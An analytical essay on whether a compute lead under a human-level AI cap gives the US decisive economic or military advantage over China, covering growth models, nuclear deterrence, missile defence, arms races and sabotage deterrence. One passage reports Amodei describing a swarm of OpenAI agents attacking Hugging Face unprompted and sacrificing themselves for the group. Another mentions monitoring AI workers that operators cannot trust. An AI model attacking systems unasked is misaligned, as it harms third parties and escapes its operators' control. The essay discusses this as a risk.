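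How fast hardware leads fade matters just as much. Sytsma inferred this from how long factories and data centres take to build, but China's main difficulty is obtaining chips to put in them. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030, the American compute lead is between 3 to 1 and 17 to 1. Given a lead of 7 to 1 in late 2026, the log gap could shrink by up to about 14 per cent a year or grow by up to about 9 per cent a year. Most of the rates in that span are more favourable to the leader than any in Sytsma's range.

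Export controls could therefore turn a temporary lead into a permanent one. In Sytsma's stable gap, the hardware lead fades at 15 per cent a year. If controls slowed this to 11 per cent, λx(λh + μ) would fall to 0.009, just below βμ at 0.010, and the gap would start to grow. If hardware leads did not fade at all, any reinvestment would make the gap keep growing.

### Whether the follower could still stop it

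Sytsma also tested two responses a follower could make once the leader's income per worker reached five times the follower's. Full-stack denial both slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware. Ecosystem containment discourages third countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and procurement rules. The table shows the share of extreme outcomes that each response averted within the 20 years.

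| Response | Strength | Averted, no intelligence explosion | Averted, intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 30.1% | 3.0% |
| | Medium | 67.5% | 6.2% |
| | Strong | 92.8% | 11.5% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| | Medium | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| | Strong | 19.3% | 0.8% |

Denial works much better without an intelligence explosion because it can weaken every link in the feedback loop. Medium denial cuts β and μ by a fifth and makes technology and hardware leads fade faster. In the development flywheel, this changes the hardware test from 0.09 against 0.02 to 0.058 against 0.034. The gap still diverges, but its logarithm doubles every 12 or 13 years instead of every 4.5. With an intelligence explosion, the same policy might lower λx only from 0.20 to 0.16, and the gap would still reinforce itself.

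The results for capped AI, which rest on only about 80 runs, qualify Sytsma's conclusion that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That conclusion fits the intelligence-explosion runs, where strong denial averted about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if the follower acted early but only 11.5 per cent at a fivefold gap. Without an explosion, strong denial worked about equally well across the earlier starting points, and at a fivefold gap it succeeded three times as often as weak denial. A follower facing capped AI may therefore have more time to act, provided that it can act forcefully.

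China would find that difficult. It could withhold rare earths from American chipmakers, but it has no obvious way to slow research inside American laboratories. The United States would be much better placed to use denial if it were falling behind.

Sytsma also assumes that a denial policy keeps its full strength for the rest of the 20 years. But according to *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve. Export controls can therefore weaken even if the policy never changes, so they delay others only for a limited time.

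### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace all human labour, including physical work. In an appendix, Sytsma relaxes this assumption and finds that the loops weaken while people still do much of the work, though divergence remains possible. But Sytsma considers only elasticities of substitution of one or more. If a cap reserved essential tasks for people, the elasticity could be below one. The deployment gap could then raise income only up to a ceiling, and with λx below zero the income gap would stop growing too.

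The two economies in the model also do not trade, apart from some movement of capital, so the leader's firms never sell AI labour to the follower. The model includes no other countries that could supply the follower with chips or machinery, or join the leader in withholding them. Sytsma represents all of this through the rates at which the gaps close, and holds those rates constant however wide the gaps become.

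Sytsma's equations represent hardware as a single quantity, so in them plentiful electricity can't make up for scarce chips or vice versa. Sytsma also assumes that markets allocate resources efficiently within each bloc and that AI systems reliably do what their operators want. A leader that had to hold back AI workers it didn't trust would deploy fewer than its hardware allowed, so its compute lead would give it less of an advantage.

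## Judging whether the lead yields a decisive military edge

A leader that keeps pulling ahead economically can spend more on its armed forces, but that may not be enough to make a rival obey. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment points out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet still can't make it give way on issues it cares about. That gap is far larger than the 22-fold lead in total output that corresponds to Sytsma's extreme cases. North Korea withstands it largely because it has nuclear weapons.

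### What decisive means against a nuclear-armed rival

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which lets a state subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which also removes the deterrent. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's standard of complete world domination. A military edge is therefore decisive if it lets the leader disarm or coerce a nuclear-armed rival without suffering unacceptable losses.

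The main obstacle is the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still reply with a devastating one. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, says an attacker could remove it in three ways: by destroying the whole arsenal at once, disabling the networks leaders use to order a launch, or building defences that stop any surviving missiles.

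Experts disagree about how much of a rival's nuclear arsenal an attack must destroy to be worthwhile. If an attack destroyed 90 per cent of a rival's 600 warheads, most academics think the remaining 60 would make it pointless. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, a compute lead could be useful well before it allows the leader to disarm a rival completely, because the leader's threats to escalate would be easier to believe.

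Winter-Levy says nuclear weapons limit how far a leader can coerce a follower, because a state will risk nuclear war over its territory or the survival of its government but not over lesser matters. A leader with dominance below the nuclear level might therefore win many disputes over trade or third countries but still be unable to impose its will on the follower.

### Faster weapons research

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, considers research problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as breaking codes, designing shaped charges and finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. A team of half a dozen mathematicians might spend a year and a million dollars on one promising idea for factoring large numbers, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand algorithms in a few minutes for a few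 hundred dollars.

Making many attempts still works when AI is capped at human level, because no single attempt has to be brilliant. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, a leader that makes 700,000 attempts has about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a follower that makes 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance. The real difference may be smaller, since copies of one model tend to have the same ideas.

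Most weapons are slow to check because someone has to build and test them. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take about a decade. Faster desk work shortens only part of such a project, a limit that engineers call Amdahl's law. In the invented example below, a new weapon normally takes four years of desk work and six years of building and testing. As in the earlier example about copying, AI makes the leader's desk work ten times as fast and the follower's 4.6 times as fast.

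| | Desk work (years) | Building and testing (years) | Total (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Follower | 0.9 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Leader | 0.4 | 6 | 6.4 |

A sevenfold lead in AI workers puts the weapon into service about six months sooner. Better simulation could also shorten testing. Generous and colleagues mention an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times as fast as traditional simulations, and regard weather as similar to the physics behind many weapons. But the follower could use such models too, and both sides would still have to build the weapon.

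OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a nation with ten times its adversary's AI compute could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. It leaves the question open for lack of measurements. If the λ of 0.4 from the pandoc experiment applied to military science, ten times as many researchers would together work about 2.5 times as fast.

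### Cyber attack, intelligence and planning

Extra labour would probably help intelligence analysis first. Winter-Levy thinks that satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals already give the United States more data than its analysts can read. AI workers of ordinary ability could read all of it.

More hackers would also find more weaknesses in a rival's networks, including those that control its nuclear weapons. But an attack on nuclear command has to work the first time, and the attacker can't rehearse it on the real network without seeming to start a war. The attacker can practise on a model, but the model is only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of a closely guarded system. The attacker would probably also need to keep its access for a long time while the defender's own AI workers looked for intruders.

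Even a successful attack on the networks might not prevent retaliation. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry sealed letters that may instruct their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. Winter-Levy suggests that a cyber attack might at best buy time for the rest of the operation.

Pruet and colleagues describe traps in military planning as moves that look attractive but turn out badly several steps later. A side that can plan further ahead can set traps its opponent can't see. A cap reduces this advantage because no AI planner would be better than a skilled human one, although a larger staff of AI planners could examine more possible moves. Armed forces also have to learn to use the plans. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks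 AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

#### What the strikes on Iran show about fast targeting

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides some evidence of how fast AI-assisted targeting can be. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the American company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds.

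On the first day of the war, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, reportedly killing between 150 and 175 people. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) describes it as the deadliest reported strike of the war. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed.

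How much AI was to blame is disputed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relays a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). An independent investigation began in March, but its results were still unreleased in July, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

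If an outdated record caused the error, more labour might have prevented it. Checking each of 1,000 targets for two hours would take 2,000 hours, which 83 AI workers could do in a day. But they would need recent images of each site, and commanders would have to wait for the results. Without such checks, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean ten wrong targets a day.

Fast targeting also matters less against a nuclear power. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear-armed rival would have to worry about every launcher it missed, however quickly it hit the others.

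### A larger industrial base

Wars between large states can last long enough for production to matter, and a leader could still automate its arms factories under a cap. The physical work would take time, however many office workers the leader had. Even with capable robots, expanding arms production eightfold would take three years at Binder's rate of about one doubling a year. As with economic growth, automating production may favour China, which has fewer chips but vast production capacity.

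### How much of Aschenbrenner's argument survives a cap

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, which he puts at 20 to 30 years. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in, but it lost the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

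The Gulf War shows that better technology can defeat a large army. It is weaker evidence that better technology would let a country disarm or rule a great power. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition wanted only to drive it out of Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. The coalition had also built its advanced weapons and trained its troops to use them before the war.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce such a lead quickly by compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. With λ at 0.4, a sevenfold lead in capped AI researchers would make the leader's research 2.2 times as fast as the follower's. The table shows how long the leader would then take to get decades ahead, with speeds given as years of ordinary progress per calendar year.

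| Follower's speed | Leader's speed | Years to gain a 20-year lead | Years to gain a 30-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 17 | 25 |
| 4.6 | 10 | 3.7 | 5.5 |

So even under a cap, the leader could get decades ahead within a few years if AI makes research very fast for both sides. But the table covers only ideas, and it leaves out any copying by the follower. In the earlier example, making desk work ten times as fast shortened a ten-year weapons project only to 6.4 years. The leader could be 20 years ahead in ideas before any of the new weapons were in service.

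A cap completely removes other parts of Aschenbrenner's argument. He thinks a lead of only months might be enough, because those months could separate human-level AI from much smarter AI. He also expects superhuman hackers to be able to shut down an opponent's forces. His points about the number of researchers and about robot factories remain.

Aschenbrenner adds that the leader could destroy even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage weapons, and factories would build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

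### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Recent research mostly contradicts the claim about submarines. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies said to threaten submarines and found that only one, using AI to process passive sonar (underwater listening), would improve detection. Sanchez calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) expects submarine protection to improve faster than the threats, partly because a navy can use the same sensors to guard its own fleet.

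Physics and equipment seem to limit the search for submarines more than a shortage of labour does. Radar hardly works in seawater, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided without detecting each other. AI workers could analyse faint signals better, but the attacker would also need sensors and underwater drones across tens of millions of square miles, including waters the rival controls.

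Some experts are less confident that submarines can stay hidden. Asia Times reports a prediction by the engineer David Stupples that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also mentions Chinese articles about a system that would cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute respond that this would take many layers of connected sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian study looking ahead to the 2050s, warned that hiding submarines may become impossible.

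Faster science could bring that date forward. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. That would give a century's worth of advances by 2040, before the last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows why a navy can't safely assume that progress will continue at today's rate.

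Extra labour would help more in finding mobile launchers, the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Militaries have many images of them, and AI can greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. The defender can respond cheaply, for example by using decoys, hanging netting over roads or driving the trucks faster. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) likewise finds that new technology might help both to track nuclear forces and to hide them.

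The attacker also has to find everything at the same time. If it has a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 launchers, and the chances are independent, it finds all of them only 37 per cent of the time. To find them all 90 per cent of the time, it needs a 99.9 per cent chance of finding each one. Missing even one launcher could be disastrous, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

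### Stopping the missiles that survive

A good enough missile defence would let an attacker miss a few of the enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike. The United States has only 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of a hit, according to pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. If the shots are independent, firing four at a warhead gives a 96 per cent chance of stopping it. But at that rate 11 warheads would use up all the interceptors, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be only 63 per cent, or lower if the enemy used decoys.

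CBO, the budget office of the US Congress, estimated in May 2026 that a much larger system would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* explains that interceptors in low orbit keep moving, so few are near an enemy's launch sites at any moment. Stopping just ten missiles at once would therefore take 7,800 interceptors, which would cost $22 million each and last about five years. Russia or China could still overwhelm the system with the missiles they have. Tom Karako, a missile-defence expert quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), notes that the estimate depends on several assumptions, including the number and type of interceptors in space.

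A larger industrial base could make a large space-based missile defence affordable. Launching the interceptors accounts for less than 5 per cent of the cost of the space layer. Most of the money goes on developing and building them, which AI and robots could make much cheaper. Pimpale argues that AI could bring a force of about 100,000 space interceptors within a superpower's normal defence budget. By CBO's ratio, these could engage about 128 missiles at once. Replacing a fifth of them every year would cost $440 billion at today's estimated price, or $44 billion if costs fell tenfold.

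#### A surprise attack without superintelligence

Pimpale's scenario is the most serious challenge to deterrence under a cap, because it requires only AI that can do most office work and programming, not superintelligence. In it, the leading country attacks in peacetime, when the victim's mobile launchers are in their garrisons and only a handful of its submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. Interceptors then shoot down any missiles the victim can still launch. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI could prepare the attack and the defenses in two to five years.

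That seems too short. Modifying a warhead takes a long time, and pimpale accepts that the need for experiments eventually limits how much AI can speed up research. A hundred thousand satellites would also be hard to hide, though pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit, for example as data centres. A rival that noticed them could keep more submarines at sea and its launchers on the road. It could also build weapons that missile defences don't stop, such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

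Pimpale expects the attacker to win this contest because its better AI would find answers to each countermeasure faster. Under a cap, however, the attacker would have more AI workers but not more capable ones. A sevenfold compute lead might make its research about twice as fast, which would help little against a rival that only has to send more submarines to sea.

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* also takes the danger seriously, but it lists three things the attacker must do at the same time: prevent a launch on warning, destroy the submarines and destroy the mobile launchers. Nobody could test the whole plan in advance, and if each part had an independent 80 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed only about half the time.

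More AI labour may therefore weaken a rival's deterrent without making an attack on it a reasonable risk. Even so, *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that deterrence could weaken if an adversary merely seems able to find a country's nuclear forces.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

From July 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not dominate the world. Historians and commentators explain this in two ways.

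One explanation is that the US nuclear monopoly was weaker than it looks. According to Sandboxx, the United States had used all its available bombs by the end of August 1945, with a third plutonium core on the way. A country needs many bombs, and aircraft to deliver them, to defeat a state as large as the Soviet Union.

The other explanation is that American leaders chose not to use their nuclear monopoly. Dialogue Review argues that the United States could in theory have used it to become an unchallengeable world government. Winter-Levy says American leaders did not want to start another war and thought the public would not tolerate an unprovoked nuclear attack.

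Both explanations are reasons to doubt that a sevenfold compute lead would bring domination. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world, and its rival could not retaliate in kind. China already has nuclear weapons, and it has AI workers too, though fewer. But if restraint was the main reason the United States did not dominate, the case is less reassuring, since another government might not show the same restraint.

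The United States also misjudged how much time it had. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, American intelligence analysts reported in 1949 that they expected a Soviet bomb by mid-1953, and that 1950 was the earliest possible date. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report.

### How well economic size predicts military outcomes

A compute lead would affect military power partly by making the leader richer, so it matters how often the richer side wins. Beckley (2018), in *The power of nations*, studied wars and disputes involving great powers over 200 years. He found that net resources, meaning what remains after a country has paid to feed, police and protect its people, predicted who prevailed better than total resources such as GDP. Measures of total resources therefore make poor countries with large populations look stronger than they are.

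Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person. On this measure, gains from AI count twice, because they raise output without adding people. In the earlier example with 100 million agents, American output relative to China's rises by a factor of 1.8 to 2.0, so American net resources relative to China's rise by a factor of 3.2 to 4. That probably overstates the change, since AI workers also consume resources, such as chips and electricity.

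PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power* reports that the standard ratio of military capabilities predicts dispute outcomes no better than guessing. A score that researchers built from the same data with machine learning does better. Material resources evidently matter, but their effect depends on how they combine, so a sevenfold lead in one of them is, by itself, weak evidence of who would win.

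## Working out the incentives to race, to stop a rival and to break the cap

A compute lead under a cap is unlikely to let a country disarm a nuclear-armed rival, so winning the race would bring less than world domination. The winner may still gain a much larger economy, better terms in negotiations and more security. Each side has to decide how much to spend on racing, whether to interfere with the other side's AI, and whether to keep to the cap.

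### How much to spend on the race

A formula that the economist Gordon Tullock introduced describes contests in which spending more raises the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. If one rival puts in effort x and the other puts in y, the first wins with probability

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The exponent r measures how much effort matters. At zero the result is a coin toss, and at a high value a slightly larger effort almost always wins. Each rival keeps spending until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. If the prize is worth V to both and they are equally able, that happens when rV/4x = 1, so each spends

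x = rV / 4

When r is 2, each spends V/2, and between them they use up the whole value of the prize.

In the last two columns of the table, a dollar buys the leader seven times as much effort as it buys the follower. Both spend the same amount, r × p × (1 − p) × V, so the leader puts in seven times the effort.

| r | Each spends, if equal | Leader's chance of winning at 7 to 1 | Each spends at 7 to 1 |
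|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | V/8 | 73% | 0.10V |
| 1 | V/4 | 88% | 0.11V |
| 2 | V/2 | 98% | 0.04V, but the follower does better to drop out |

In the bottom row, the follower would pay 4 per cent of the prize's value for a 2 per cent chance of winning it. A large lead can therefore make a race less intense. But a follower with little chance of winning by spending has more reason to try something else, such as sabotage or secretly breaking the cap.

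A cap probably lowers r, because more chips then only mean more AI workers. Without a cap, the first developer to automate AI research might leave the others behind for good, so a lead of a few weeks could decide the contest. If the contest is mainly about research, and each side's chance of winning is proportional to the speed of its research, r might be as low as the λ of 0.4 from the pandoc experiment. A sevenfold lead in compute would then give the leader a 69 per cent chance of winning. There may also be no single prize. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line. In a contest that never ends, a side that loses one year's round can still win later ones.

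However, a cap may only redirect the race, since the number of AI workers would be the main thing left to compete over. Money that would have gone into larger training runs could go into chips, memory and power stations. If a lead in chips is then self-reinforcing, as in Sytsma's hardware loop, a small early advantage could again decide the outcome, and r would be high after all.

Governments' beliefs about r matter as much as its true value. Two equal rivals that both think r is 2 will each spend four times as much as two that think it is 0.5. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the danger of an all-out race comes from the expectation that whoever builds general AI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A cap that both sides trusted would make that expectation harder to hold.

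### Cutting corners on safety

Rivals can also get ahead by skipping precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

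Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety to Δ below the leader's, which gives it a safe AI with probability s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. The leader can raise its own safety until these two amounts are equal, so

s = Δ / e

If the lead, Δ, is larger than e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. If the lead is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If e is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 per cent.

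Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know no team's, not even their own. The table shows what their formulas give in four cases.

| Teams | µ | Enmity | Disaster, knowing nothing | Disaster, knowing own capability | Disaster, knowing everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
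| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Disaster is less likely when µ is high, because skill then matters more than skipping precautions does. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own skill nor their rivals', because teams that learn they are weak, or nearly level with a rival, take more risks.

In this model, a cap should lower enmity, e, because a rival that reaches human level first gains only a few months' lead. With two teams, µ at 1 and full information, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk of disaster from 67 per cent to about 10 per cent. But the cap also brings the teams' capabilities closer together. If the lead shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 while e stays at 0.5, the leader's safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A cap therefore makes the leader more careful only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

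In a race to run the most AI workers, skipping precautions may gain a country little. If monitoring the workers takes up 10 per cent of its chips, dropping the monitoring adds 11 per cent to its workforce, which is small next to a sevenfold lead. This resembles the high-µ case, in which being careful puts developers at little disadvantage.

Disasters would still be possible under a cap. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to, and even sacrificed themselves for the group. Amodei fears a more capable swarm with the same faults. A cap would limit each agent's capability but not the size of the swarm.

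### When waiting looks worse than fighting

A follower that expects to fall further behind may prefer to act while it is still strong. But war destroys things both sides want, so a decision to fight needs explaining. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. Both countries would do better to split what they are disputing roughly 80 to 20 than to fight over it.

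Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might fight rather than reach a bargain. One is that each side has private information about its strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may offer a fair bargain today, but it can't bind itself to honour it once it is strong enough to demand more.

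A simple condition shows when this makes a preventive attack worthwhile. Let V be the value of everything in dispute, p the share the follower could expect to win by fighting now, and q the share it could defend later. War costs the follower C, and the leader can hand over concessions worth B before the balance shifts. Fighting now gives the follower pV − C and waiting gives it B + qV, so it gains by attacking if

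(p − q)V > C + B

The numbers in the table are made up. V is 100, p is 0.45 and there are no concessions. War reduces the follower's payoff by 40. Sabotage prevents half the loss from waiting but reduces the payoff by 8, which includes the risk of retaliation.

| Case | Follower's later share | Loss from waiting | Does war pay? | Does sabotage pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 45 | Yes | Yes |
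| Cap, but the lead keeps growing | 25 | 20 | No | Yes |
| Cap, and the lead settles | 38 | 7 | No | No |

The losses from a war between nuclear powers would be far greater than 40 on this scale, so war probably wouldn't be worthwhile even without a cap. Sabotage would bring smaller losses, and under a cap, whether it is worthwhile depends largely on whether the follower thinks the compute lead will keep growing.

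Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* finds that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war. The leader can make up for a fall of 2 points a year in the follower's share with yearly concessions, but if the share falls by 45 points in one year, the leader may have nothing large enough to offer in time. A cap slows the shift, because a lead in AI workers can grow only as fast as chips, data centres and efficient software allow.

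Powell describes another cause of war, in which a state compares the cost of deterring an attack with the expected cost of eliminating the threat. This can lead to war under a cap even if the balance of power never changes. If keeping up with the leader cost the follower 2 a year for ever, and it discounted future costs at 5 per cent a year, the total would be 40, the same as the cost of the war in the table.

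A rising state can avoid some of this by limiting its own future power. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, gives demilitarised zones and abandoned armament programmes as examples. A human-level cap is a similar but incomplete limit, because the leader can still buy more chips. A worried follower might therefore ask for a limit on chips as well, but the leader would have to give up its main advantage to accept.

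Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), arguing that even a state without advanced AI would keep many ways to threaten an attacker's cities. If missile defences improved greatly, for example, the state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country, as criminals smuggle drugs. Fearon concludes that the prospect of a rival getting advanced AI first doesn't justify panic or preventive attack. The argument covers superintelligence too, so it should apply with more force to capped AI.

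But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before advanced AI arrives, when neither side knows what the other has. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. A cap could make that uncertainty permanent, since each side would always have to wonder whether the other had secretly exceeded it. Miles Brundage disagrees with Kreps about speed, because competition already leads developers to cut corners.

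### Threatening sabotage instead of war

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to turn the temptation to sabotage into a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Each great power would threaten to disable any rival AI project that looked like a bid for dominance. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists the means as cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on the computing and energy infrastructure that training needs. MAIM is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs do AI research fully autonomously.

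Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the threat of sabotage is realistic. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, most labs have lax security, and a hostile power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM stops a project beforehand instead of punishing an attack afterwards. The saboteur can stay anonymous, because the risk of losing the project deters the rival no matter who carries out the sabotage.

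Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that states could run such a system. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. A state might not know how far its rival had got, and the rival could rebuild destroyed data centres. The saboteur would also have to fear escalation. They point out that US nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

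Other critics question whether the threat would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state loses the same thing whether it stops its project or a rival destroys it, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still push the state towards less alarming methods and make it spend money on protection. They add that red lines needn't be exact, since nobody has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. Their reply answers the complaint about vagueness better than the one about escalation, which they treat as a danger of any race to superintelligence.

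A cap would give MAIM a clearer red line, because states would have agreed on what neither may build. It would also remove much of the reason for sabotage. One defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, said that a state is threatened by the gap between its AI and its rival's, rather than by how good the rival's AI is. Stealing the rival's model would therefore count as a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. Under a cap, the gap in quality closes within months even without sabotage.

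Sabotage is a poor way to close the remaining gap in quantity. Destroying one site might halt a crucial training run, but AI workers can run almost anywhere. Colossus 2, the world's largest data centre, has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. If China had destroyed that many of the 14.4 million in the United States at the end of 2025, American compute would have fallen only from 7.2 to 6.6 times China's. To draw level, China would have had to destroy about 86 per cent of American AI compute, which would look like an attack on the whole economy.

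A few authors prefer to make attacks and early leads matter less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. RAND argues elsewhere that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they are better at withstanding the disruption it causes. For a follower under a cap, spending on resilience also requires few chips and gives the leader no excuse to retaliate.

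### Who would break the cap first

The contest formula can also be used to compare what each side would gain by secretly building better AI. In the table, r is 1 and the leader has seven times the follower's compute, so the leader starts with an 87.5 per cent chance of winning and the follower with 12.5 per cent. Each row assumes that only one side cheats and that each of its secret AI workers is worth several ordinary ones.

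| One secret AI worker is worth | Leader's chance if it cheats | Follower's chance if it cheats | Risk of being caught that deters the leader | Risk of being caught that deters the follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ordinary ones | 93% | 22% | 6% | 44% |
| 7 ordinary ones | 98% | 50% | 11% | 75% |
| 49 ordinary ones | 99.7% | 87.5% | 12% | 86% |

The last two columns assume that a side caught cheating loses everything. If cheating raises a side's chance of winning from p to p′, and the other side catches it with probability d, the side gains from cheating only if (1 − d)p′ is more than p. The follower has much more to gain from cheating than the leader and less to lose, so deterring the follower would take much better inspections.

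A risk of disaster has the same effect. If AI above the cap had a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that ruined both sides, the leader's 98 per cent would fall to 78, which is worse than the 87.5 per cent it gets by keeping to the cap. The follower's 50 per cent would fall to 40, which is still more than three times what it gets under the cap.

But the leader would also break the cap if it thought the follower was already breaking it. In the middle row, with the same risk of disaster, the leader would have a 40 per cent chance of winning if it stayed within the cap and 70 per cent if it broke it too. The follower would then be left with 10 per cent, less than the 12.5 it started with, so both would be worse off than if they had kept to the cap. josefely (2026) uses similar game theory in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* to explain why slowing down alone doesn't work.

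The follower has the stronger motive to break the cap, but the leader may break it first because it finds cheating easier. A follower can reach the permitted level by copying others, but to go beyond it, it would have to do the research itself, with fewer chips for experiments. If the follower could build secret workers worth only two ordinary ones each, while the leader's were worth seven, both sides would gain roughly 10 percentage points.

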